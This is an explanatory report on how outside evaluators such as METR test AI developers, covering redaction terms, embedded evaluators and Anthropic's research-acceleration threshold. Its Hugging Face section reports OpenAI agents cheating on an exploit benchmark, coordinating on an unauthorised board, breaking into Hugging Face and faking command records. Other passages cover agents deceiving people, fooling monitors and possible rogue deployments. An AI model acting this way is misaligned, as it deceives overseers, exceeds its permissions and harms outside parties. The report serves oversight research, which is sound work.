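Her argument starts from the two main sources of progress, which are better algorithms and more computing power for training. Let *a* be the growth rate from algorithms and *c* the growth rate from training compute. If total growth doubles while *c* stays the same, the new rate for algorithms is

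2(*a* + *c*) − *c* = 2*a* + *c*

which is 2 + *c*/*a* times the old one. If *c* is between half of *a* and equal to it, algorithms must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra uses a slightly wider range of 2 to 3, because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes the two are equally important and that the rate of discovery depends on the square root of each. With no extra computing power for experiments, researchers' output would have to rise 4 to 9 times to make discovery 2 to 3 times faster. New ideas also get harder to find, so she suggests the necessary increase in output might now be about tenfold. That is close to what the staff reported, although both numbers are very uncertain.

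### Did METR change Anthropic's mind?

Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn, revised the relevant passage of its prospectus twice in just over two weeks.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 October | Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it may notice an acceleration only after it has happened |
| 29 October | METR's access ends |
| 2 November | Anthropic adds that this has happened in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
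| 5 November | METR publishes its assessment and its review of the August report |
| 9 November | Anthropic releases Claude Mythos 5.2 and writes that this model has not met the threshold, though it is uncertain |
| 10 November | Anthropic states that it has met the threshold |

Zinner notes that the last two statements can both be true, because one is about a single model and the other about the company's future research. Anthropic said on 10 November that it based its decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

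The timing suggests, but does not prove, that METR influenced Anthropic. METR published on a Thursday, and by the following Tuesday Anthropic had shifted its position in the direction METR's findings supported. Anthropic also removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any of its current models as exceeding the threshold.

METR's findings could have influenced both revisions, even the one of 2 November, which came three days before METR published. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's text, so it must have seen a version before publication. METR's staff had also been asking questions at the company for eleven weeks.

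METR may have influenced Anthropic's lawyers as much as its researchers. A company that misleads investors in a prospectus can be sued, and Anthropic was telling investors that no current model exceeded the threshold. Leaving that passage unchanged would have been riskier once a respected outsider was about to say publicly that the company might have crossed the threshold in July. No public evidence shows that this is why Anthropic acted, but a reviewer could plausibly have an effect this way without telling the developer anything new.

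One argument against METR's influence is that all the underlying data came from Anthropic. By August, the company had written privately that a factor of two was plausible, and its published estimates kept rising. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, traces the rise from at least 1.5 in the Opus 5.5 system card in September to about 1.7 in a later card for a Haiku model, and then to METR's 1.9 once the newest internal models were included. Given this rise, Anthropic would probably have declared the threshold met before long, whatever METR wrote.

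Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. His remark is consistent with the private version of the August report, which Anthropic wrote before METR had finished its work. He also had an obvious reason to say so, since a company would rather not appear to have learned about its own research from outsiders.

METR and Anthropic also gave different grounds, since METR mostly measured progress that had already happened and Anthropic relied on expectations. This weakens the case for METR's influence only slightly, because METR had also seen Anthropic's forecasts for future models and could not discuss them publicly. *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A* (Hunt, 2026) reports that Anthropic was already saying at the start of November that future models might soon reach the threshold and that current ones had not.

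METR probably affected when and how openly Anthropic announced the change more than it affected what the company believed. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing dated drafts of its decision or saying whether it considered METR's findings as evidence. But without METR, the public would not have learned that the private August report was less certain than the public one.

The threshold is an early warning, and meeting it doesn't mean that Anthropic now considers the risk high. Once it is met, the company plans to record all critical work on AI development and use AI to search those records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also plans ambitious security research and more systematic checks for misalignment. Anthropic said on 10 November that it was still "evaluating the implications." Its policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry,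 which it says it cannot commit to following alone.

### Wording, evidence, conclusions and releases

The changes that followed five of these reviews differ a good deal in depth.

| Review | Wording | Evidence | Conclusion | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss method, 2025 | Clarified | New data and tests | Unchanged | Went ahead |
| Sabotage report, Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unclear | Unclear | Unchanged | Already out |
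| Sabotage report, Opus 4.6 | Revised | Unclear | Unchanged | Already out |
| Automated research, February 2026 | Corrected | Still inadequate, according to METR | Unchanged | Already out |
| Automated research, August 2026 | Prospectus revised twice | Unclear | Threshold met, with METR's influence uncertain | No announced change |

METR agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk every time, so the unchanged conclusions don't show that Anthropic ignored METR. METR objected mainly to Anthropic's arguments, and the company's response to those objections was mixed. For example, it corrected its presentation of the February evidence but did not provide enough new evidence to satisfy METR.

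Timing explains most of the last column. METR published its review of the Opus 4 report about five months after that model's release. For Opus 4.6, the gap was about five weeks for the sabotage report and three months for the section on automated research. By then Anthropic could have withdrawn or restricted either model but could no longer delay its launch. Only the gpt-oss reviewers gave advice before a release.

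OpenAI postponed gpt-oss in July 2025, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company needed time for more safety tests. He did not attribute the delay to outside advice, though work on the reviewers' recommendations may have taken some of the extra time. Apollo had given more direct advice when it told Anthropic not to deploy an early checkpoint of Opus 4, but Anthropic apparently never intended to sell that version.

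Outside advice could also delay a release without the public finding out, because developers often keep their launch dates secret and don't have to explain moving a date they never announced.

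## How outside findings are reported, and who approves the text

The public learns about most outside tests from documents that the developer could edit, cut or block. If outsiders are meant to check developers' claims, this control matters as much as the testing, because a careful test doesn't help readers if the developer has rewritten the result. METR's recent reports are the easiest to compare because they usually open with a note on the terms of the work.

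### Three METR engagements

METR did three projects in 2026, each under different terms. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol for OpenAI, tested Claude Opus 5.5 for Anthropic, and studied whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol, June | Claude Opus 5.5, September | Anthropic assessment, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment to METR | None | None | None |
| First draft | METR | METR | METR |
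| Developer's power to edit | OpenAI's communications and legal staff reviewed the text | Anthropic could edit the text | Anthropic could remove non-public information |
| Developer's approval | Required | Both sides agreed on a final text | Not required for the conclusions |
| Redactions disclosed | None mentioned | None mentioned in the opening note | Yes, with a table of important evidence |

OpenAI had the most formal power. It had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. This right probably covered METR's main conclusion, because METR had rejected its own time-horizon estimates for the model and relied partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI gave it. METR describes an informal understanding that OpenAI would check the report for confidential information and leave the conclusions alone. It says it changed neither its conclusions nor its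 tone after the review.

METR had tested GPT-5 under similar terms in 2025. Sato, a METR employee, later listed in an online comment what the published report had left out, including details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report METR had sent OpenAI. Readers of the report could not have known what was missing, although the cuts sound harmless and Sato said that none of them affected the conclusions.

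For Opus 5.5, METR wrote a summary, Anthropic had the chance to edit it, and METR signed off on the version in Anthropic's system card. METR could refuse to approve text it disagreed with. But readers see only the agreed version, so they can't tell what, if anything, Anthropic changed.

METR evaluated Mythos 5.2 under the same terms. METR had already published a much better-informed assessment of Anthropic when its summary came out with Anthropic's system card, and it referred readers to that assessment for a fuller picture.

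The terms have not improved steadily. In the spring of 2026, four companies had no right under their agreements with METR to approve its public report on the industry. Yet that October, Anthropic could still veto Jurkovic and colleagues' review of its misalignment argument or redact any part of it, though it did neither. The reviewers had started work before Anthropic announced a new approach to outside evaluators, and they expected different terms in future. Even two METR reports on Anthropic published 16 days apart, this review and the November assessment, had quite different terms.

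### Payment and dependence

METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations or reviews, but companies give it model access and tokens. It uses these for evaluations and for its own research and engineering, as *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) also reports. METR could probably pay for ordinary use of public models from its donations, but it could not buy access to unreleased ones, and a developer can withdraw that access at any time.

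Anthropic has a very different arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture, which it named in September 2026 as the first embedded evaluator of its models. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic will fund the evaluation directly. It says the money should come from a common pool or from governments, but argues that neither source exists yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code.

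A month later, Anthropic published its own conditions for evaluators in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). They should not own shares in the developer they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is big enough to survive losing Anthropic's fees, so it may meet the financial condition. But because it uses Claude so widely, it would be harder to argue that it has no operational reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic. METR takes no fees, but it can't do much of its work without developers' cooperation. A strict reading of the operational condition might exclude both.

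Paying testers from a common pool would remove one source of pressure, because no single company could stop paying a tester that criticised it. But the tester would still need each company's permission to see its unreleased models. Stanciuc also points out that there is no standard yet for what embedded evaluators may see or must report, so this is set by contract.

### METR's disclosure rule

METR produced its two reports of 5 November 2026 on Anthropic under a rule that allows the developer to remove non-public information. METR may say publicly that the developer removed information and whether any of METR's findings depended significantly on it.

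Under the rule, METR published a table in November of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and told readers that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Under the terms for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI could have blocked a conclusion that rested on such evidence, and METR's report gives no sign that METR had secured a right to tell readers if that happened.

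A developer can therefore still withhold evidence, but readers will know it has, which gives it some reason to redact less. The rule also gives readers more reason to think the published evidence is a fair sample when METR reports that nothing important to its conclusions is missing, as it did for most of its spring report on four companies.

But the rule leaves several gaps:

- Readers still can't check the evidence. METR found some redactions hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.
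- METR decides what counts as important. In the spring, companies removed details that supported some of its key claims, and METR did not flag every case. It also says that it set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions.
- A developer can withhold information before METR sees it. Brinsa notes that Anthropic could decline individual requests during the autumn assessment, although METR got more access than it had expected.
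- Outsiders may not learn about a refusal. In its confidentiality policy, METR warns staff that merely confirming they lack access to something can reveal secrets by elimination.

Companies in the spring assessment also had the right to withdraw silently, which no rule about redactions can make up for. Suppose that a share *b* of companies would look bad in an assessment, that each of these withdraws with probability *w*, and that the others always stay. The share of bad cases among the companies that remain is then

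b(1 − w) / (1 − bw)

If one company in five would look bad in an assessment and half of those withdraw, the share of companies that look bad falls from 20% to about 11%, and the industry looks safer than it is. No company is known to have withdrawn from METR's assessment, but under these terms the public would not have found out if one had.

METR also doesn't always judge whether a developer was right to keep something secret. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 argument about automated research, METR tried to mark where non-public evidence had influenced its conclusions, but it did not consider whether Anthropic should have published that evidence.

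### Whether the November redactions were justified

Anthropic said its redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." According to Brinsa, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish conceded that the redactions made the assessment harder to verify, but said the removed details had commercial value and might help competitors speed up their research.

Withholding these details can be justified on safety grounds, because METR was studying whether AI research was becoming dangerously fast, and publishing them could help speed it up. But Anthropic would also want to keep them from competitors for commercial reasons, so outsiders can't tell how much it removed for safety. METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's own judgment "much more than would be ideal."

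Six weeks earlier, METR's Ajeya Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, had proposed a higher standard in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra argues that the science of these risks is too young for anyone to certify a company's claims, so outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Scientists outside the companies could then form their own views, and competing developers could learn from each other's safety work. Readers could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to hire a friendly evaluator and publish only the verdict.

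Cotra's example is METR's August investigation of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. METR did not publish its prompts or code, but she thinks anyone who reads the report carefully can interpret the incident about as well as she can. Readers could not do this with the November assessment, because most of the best evidence was missing. People outside Anthropic had to trust METR's scientific judgment on a question about which both METR and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain.

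Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but thought a redacted report was better than none. He suggests that Congress should demand the full version. A second qualified reader, in Congress or elsewhere, could check METR's judgment while keeping Anthropic's methods secret from its competitors.

### How developers present outside work

Most people who read about an outside test will read the developer's account of it. A useful account would name the tester and state what access it had and for how long, what it found, and what the developer did in response.

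Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 comes close. It describes what access Apollo and AISI had, why Apollo gave no verdict, and Anthropic's own work on the refusals AISI found.

Anthropic presented METR's work on Opus 5.5 in three places, with very different amounts of detail. METR's own text in the system card describes its ten business days of access, the five tasks, and the limits of the exercise. The card's executive summary has only one sentence about "external testing," which omits METR's name and its caveat that it was not verifying any threshold.

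The launch announcement, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), is shorter still. It names METR and a firm called Frontier Design as outside testers, then goes straight on to the model's record score in Anthropic's own alignment audit. A hurried reader could easily conclude that METR had checked the model's alignment, which METR had explicitly not attempted.

OpenAI's claims about GPT-5.6 also go further than METR's findings. METR had concluded only that GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of Critical, the top level, for AI self-improvement. In its system card, OpenAI says that none of the GPT-5.6 models reaches High, the level below. OpenAI may well be right, but METR's published conclusion doesn't establish this, because a model could reach High without reaching Critical.

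In its earlier card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI named its outside testers and summarised what they found, but did not report any response to Apollo's findings. METR published the dates of its access separately.

Google has given less information about time. The only duration miclchen found was "a number of weeks" for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

These details matter because a score can depend more on the tester than on the model. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, a critique of how developers report their tests, gives an example from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that METR developed. On part of it, Anthropic scored Claude Sonnet 3.6 at 0.21 and the newer Sonnet 3.7 at 0.24. METR had already scored the older model at 0.51. The difference between the two organisations' methods therefore changed the older model's score by 0.30, ten times the difference between the two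 models in Anthropic's test.

The critique also reports that Meta did a poor job of eliciting its model's capabilities in some hacking tests, and that other researchers found much stronger performance when they redid them. It acknowledges that its examples are cherry-picked, because developers publish too little for a systematic comparison. Still, anyone who saw only Anthropic's figures for Sonnet would have had no reason to suspect that the older model could do more than twice as well. METR's published score revealed the problem, and outside testing provides this benefit even if the developer doesn't agree or respond.

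### Do testers soften their findings?

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, has only authority that Anthropic can revoke, and is too close to the company socially. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably force METR to step aside. For example, an accountant who had lived with or dated someone at the audited company would normally have a conflict of interest.

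*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that other critics have attacked some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose members have long warned about catastrophic risks from AI. Someone with those ties might exaggerate the danger, while a tester with friends at the company might play it down, and there is no reason to think the two biases would cancel out.

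Outside testers have published findings unfavorable to the companies. METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February argument about automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, and later thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its own warning threshold by July. Apollo advised against deploying an early version of Opus 4. In October 2026, METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and had found several new vulnerabilities.

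These cases show that developers let some unwelcome findings be published, but not that testers publish everything they should. METR, for example, has acknowledged leaving out some unflattering claims. It also instructs staff, in its confidentiality policy, to base comments about developers on public information and to avoid sweeping judgments outside official statements. This is a sensible way to protect secrets, but it makes casual remarks by staff unlikely to reveal what METR's reports leave out.

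Most of the published criticisms concern a weak argument, a misleading phrase or a fault the developer could repair. No tester discussed here has told the public that a model already on sale was too dangerous to sell. Apollo's warning came closest, but it concerned an early version. Perhaps no model on sale was too dangerous, but this means nobody has seen whether a developer would allow a tester to publish that conclusion.

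When a tester depends on a developer for access, readers should trust the tester's criticism more than its reassurance. Suppose a tester always writes a reassuring report when a developer's safeguards are good, and does so one time in five when they are bad. A reassuring report is then five times as likely when the safeguards are good as when they are bad. If the wish to keep access raises one in five to one in two, the report is only twice as likely when the safeguards are good, so it is much weaker evidence that they are. Criticism doesn't lose value in this way, because a tester who wants to please the developer has little reason to invent it.

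METR has said that it never intended to claim to have audited anything or to provide meaningful oversight. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, it warned the public not to rely on it for "robust formal oversight or accountability." It still considered the evaluation a step forward, because testers and companies can work out good methods before formal oversight adds friction.

In a September 2026 essay that Gyges quotes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls embedded evaluators such as METR the key step in verifying companies' commitments, and compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. But METR sees only what Anthropic agrees to show it, while a bank supervisor has legal power to demand documents, and the bank can't end the inspection because it dislikes the questions.

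## Testing a release compared with examining the developer

Bank supervisors also differ from most outside testers in that they don't wait for a product launch. METR has argued since January 2025 that AI companies need the same steady attention, because a model can do harm inside the company before any customer uses it. If so, outside testers might achieve more by studying how a developer trains, runs and monitors its models than by spending the same effort on each launch. Several projects in 2026 put this idea into practice.

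### Harm before the launch

METR points out that a model can be stolen as soon as the company has trained it, and that withdrawing the model from sale or stopping staff from using it doesn't remove this risk. METR therefore wants companies to forecast a model's abilities before training it, and to avoid training one that their safeguards couldn't handle. At a minimum, it wants them to test for dangerous abilities before employees use the model widely. METR compares this to research on dangerous pathogens, where strict security begins long before anyone has a product.

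A launch date also leaves the developer little time to respond to what testers find. If they report a serious fault three days before launch, the company can add a filter, publish a warning or postpone the launch, but it can't retrain the model and test it again in those three days. Apollo did not even have time to build informative tests for Claude Opus 4.6.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it was trying to become an embedded evaluator, but OpenAI's account supports it. According to OpenAI, the model that primarily drove the incident was a research prototype that the company did not intend to release. Release tests would therefore not have covered that model,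 however much time the testers had.

Release testing picked up part of the problem. In June, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated unusually often. About 5% of the agents involved ran on that model, and the July attack grew out of an attempt to cheat on a test. But METR's own tasks could not have shown what would happen when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents at once and they found each other through a shared store of software packages, because that depended on how OpenAI had set up its computers. OpenAI later disclosed that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, before METR published its results for Sol.

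### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's first assessment of whole companies covered 16 February to 16 March 2026, and METR published its Frontier Risk Report in May. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought. They also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast it was progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company, which then approved which confidential details METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report on all four companies and sent them a draft a week before publication.

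METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment," a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It looked for evidence of three things:

- **Means.** METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. Agents could finish software projects that would take experts days or weeks if progress was cheap to check. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an adversary.
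- **Motive.** METR gave little weight to staged tests of misbehaviour and relied more on real incidents, including some that companies had reported to it privately. Agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits in order to finish, or to appear to have finished. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.
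- **Opportunity.** The companies' monitoring systems had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but they varied in quality, and an agent could disable or fool them. METR still thought that monitoring the models' reasoning was likely to work, because the companies' best models could not carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down.

METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep one going if the company made shutting it down a high priority. In its progress report, METR says broad analysis and deep access let it set this limit on the risk "without the caveats needed by previous projects."

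A release test can rarely support such a statement, because it mostly measures means, or what the model is able to do. Suppose testers think there is a 50% chance that a company's agents are able to run a large rogue deployment. If they know nothing else, they can only say that the risk is at most 50%. If evidence from inside the company shows that capable agents would try this at most 10% of the time, and that the company would fail to stop at most 20% of attempts, the upper bound falls to 1% (50% × 10% × 20%). Such figures would be very uncertain in practice, but testers can use this kind of evidence to put an upper bound on the risk even when the model is too capable for the tests to rule anything out.

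METR also had access to the companies' strongest internal models. A pre-release test of one model can't support a conclusion about a more capable model that the company keeps internal.

The statement covered only February and March, and METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. It relied on information from the companies, and METR says it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability. The statement did not cover what customers might do with a model, such as planning a biological attack.

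The events of July fit METR's account of motive well. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to pass a test and showed no sign of seeking lasting power. OpenAI had taken part in the pilot and received a private report, but a correct general warning did not stop its agents from escaping and breaking in. A one-month study of four companies was unlikely to find the particular gap they used.

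### Six days at OpenAI

After the break-in, OpenAI let two METR employees and one from Redwood Research work at its offices for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives their findings. The agents had been working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which they must attack a program through one specified weakness. The benchmark's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited that way.

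Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. Within hours of setting up a message board, they had worked out how to generate the secret codes that would prove success. OpenAI had not switched on any check of their transcripts, but the agents believed the automatic scorer would read them and disqualify any agent that had obtained a code improperly. They spent days looking for a way around this supposed check, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

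METR found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Their reasoning showed that they knew the attack was out of bounds. In at least 7% of the transcripts, an agent faked records to make it look as if it had run one command when it had run another, though all the examples METR found were small trials.

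OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit, but the return visits gave METR much more reason to think its sample was representative. For the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back a third time and supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, many of them new. By the end, METR estimated that it had slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

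The investigators still couldn't answer some of the most useful questions. They could not run the prototype or retrieve data directly from OpenAI's systems. OpenAI said it had locked its own researchers out of the prototype too. OpenAI chose the dates, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, which did not include how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, why the safeguards failed or whether OpenAI's planned repairs would work. The investigation also excluded the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

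Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. These agents made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. METR saw no sign that the agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol lied, but could not rule it out.

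OpenAI was conducting its own investigation and had hired outside security advisers. The company says METR and Redwood informed its analysis, but its technical report does not identify a conclusion that changed because of their work. METR and Redwood's clearest contribution was to give the public an account of the agents' reasoning written by people outside OpenAI who had read much of the raw material.

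### From promises to contracts

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators permanently, whatever its competitors did. In the passage that Gyges quotes, Amodei also wants them to report incidents and to help assess both the finished models and how the company trains them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September to give outsiders employee-like access too. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support but committed to nothing. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

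These promises left most of the details open. In their GovAI paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues propose terms that would make them more concrete:

- Evaluators should cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, the permissions and security controls on those agents, and the models' alignment (whether they pursue the goals their developers intend).
- They should see as much as the employees who do similar work.
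- A named senior employee should answer for the company's response, and serious or unresolved concerns should go to the board or another oversight body.
- The company should publish which recommendations it will adopt, with a timetable, and explain why it is declining the others.
- Contracts should protect evaluators who test within the agreed limits, and preserve their right to report wrongdoing to the authorities.

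The authors would like the most serious unresolved cases to go to a government body eventually, but they think this may be hard to arrange while assessments are voluntary.

Illinois has made one kind of outside scrutiny compulsory. Its SB 315 requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework that includes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. They must also hire a third party every year to audit whether they comply with that section of the law. A company can't refuse this audit the way it can refuse to work with METR. But the audit checks whether the company did what the law and its own framework require, so a company could pass while following a weak framework. An annual audit may also come too late for systems that change every few weeks.

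By December 2026, embedded assessment had begun at Anthropic and was starting at OpenAI. Anthropic announced on 15 October that a METR team had started receiving employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team had six members, with company equipment and workspace. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

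OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Apollo will examine four claims, including that training did not reward models for working against their developers and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any such attempt. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful actions. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. The fourth organisation is Transluce, a nonprofit research lab.

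Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of organisations but thinks the agreements fall short of Altman's promise. Altman had spoken of access like an employee's, whereas OpenAI gives each team some of the resources its researchers use, depending on what the assessment needs. The difference matters most when evaluators find something unexpected, because a team with access to one training run may not be able to investigate the problem in the next. But a narrow assessment with a clear claim to test may be easier to finish and to judge.

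None of this yet shows whether embedded assessment works as an ongoing check. Apollo's four-month pilot will end in March 2027 if it began when OpenAI announced it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such work "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

### Why release tests are still needed

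Some dangers hardly exist until the public can use a model. A company's employees are a limited group it has chosen and can watch, while a public model may reach millions of strangers, a few of whom want to commit crimes or build weapons. METR accepts that release tests are needed, but wanted more emphasis on other measures, partly because they were "much more neglected." That was a good reason in January 2025, but it becomes weaker as testers place staff inside companies. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that embedding staff may take people away from release tests.

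Release tests also follow a schedule that outsiders can see. Outsiders don't test every major model, but when a developer launches one, readers can check the system card for the usual testers and ask why one is missing, as they did when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without AISI's tests. Readers may never learn that a company dropped out of a periodic assessment. The Frontier Risk Report, for example, allowed companies to withdraw silently. Testers who run similar tests at each launch can also show how models change over time.

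Testing a release also requires less trust between the two sides. A tester with an API can measure a model's abilities without hearing office conversations or learning how the company trains its next model. Embedded staff may learn such secrets by accident. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting them, giving them company-managed devices, and making them wait before working for a competitor. These measures may be reasonable for a six-person team that stays for months, but they would be excessive for a small group of biologists with a prepared set of questions. A foreign government institute might be unable to accept them.

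Finally, a release forces the developer to decide whether the model is safe enough to sell and which safeguards to add, and the developer usually publishes its reasons. If testers report a problem at that point, the developer can use the finding immediately, provided it can fix the problem quickly. A quarterly report may be better informed but arrive when the developer has no decision to make, which makes it easier to postpone a response.

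### Cost, depth, independence and power

Work inside a company can take little labour or a great deal. The table gives estimates of the on-site labour for three projects at OpenAI, excluding preparation and writing.

| Project | People | Time on site | Working days of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face investigation | 3 | 6 days | up to 18 |
| METR and Redwood's test of monitoring, October 2026 | 2 | 3 weeks | about 30 |
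| Apollo's pilot | 6 | 4 months | about 500 |

METR does not say how many people work on a release test. If three people spent ten business days on one, it would take 30 days of labour, and Apollo's pilot would take as much labour as about 17 release tests. API use can also be expensive. The Hugging Face investigators used roughly $400,000 of free credits in six days. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that the pace of AI development and the rising cost of computing are already putting pressure on outside testers. A permanent team could save some effort because it wouldn't have to negotiate access and learn the company's systems each time. Anthropic released three major models in ten weeks that autumn, and one team could have studied the monitoring and training practices behind all of them.

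Work inside companies has clearly gone deeper than release testing. Testers with only API access could not have traced 1,200 agents across a message board, and METR's autumn finding that the pace of Anthropic's progress had probably doubled also relied on internal records. But these projects differed from release tests in access as well as timing, so their depth doesn't show that working without a launch date helped. A developer could give release testers its monitoring records too. AISI's months of work on OpenAI's biological safeguards support this point, because they led to repairs even though the products were about to launch. Early and repeated access may therefore matter more than whether outsiders study a model or a company.

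Testers' independence depends more on their contract than on where they work. METR had more editorial freedom in the Frontier Risk Report than in its test of GPT-5.6 Sol a few weeks later. But working more closely with a company creates new pressures. During the Hugging Face investigation, METR knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. METR says this affected some of its judgment calls about drafting and redactions, though it stands by its conclusions. A release tester has a similar reason to be careful, but a company loses less by offering an API than by opening its offices after an embarrassing accident.

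Neither kind of work gives outsiders the power to overrule a developer. Outsiders working inside a company can at least report a fault when fixing it won't delay a launch. When METR reviewed Anthropic's internal monitoring in March 2026, the company fixed one weakness in less than a day. It is less clear whether an embedded team could persuade a company to stop a training run or take a model away from its own staff, which might cost far more than a repair. Charnock and colleagues propose taking unresolved concerns to the board, but this would help only if the board were willing to overrule management.

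An embedded team could also run the release test, starting with early checkpoints and continuing until the company decides whether to release the model. This would combine the inside knowledge gained from a long assessment with the pressure of a pending decision. Anthropic had the chance to try this that autumn. METR's team had begun working there weeks before Mythos 5.2 launched on 9 November, but METR's summary in the system card still relied on observations it had recorded in September.
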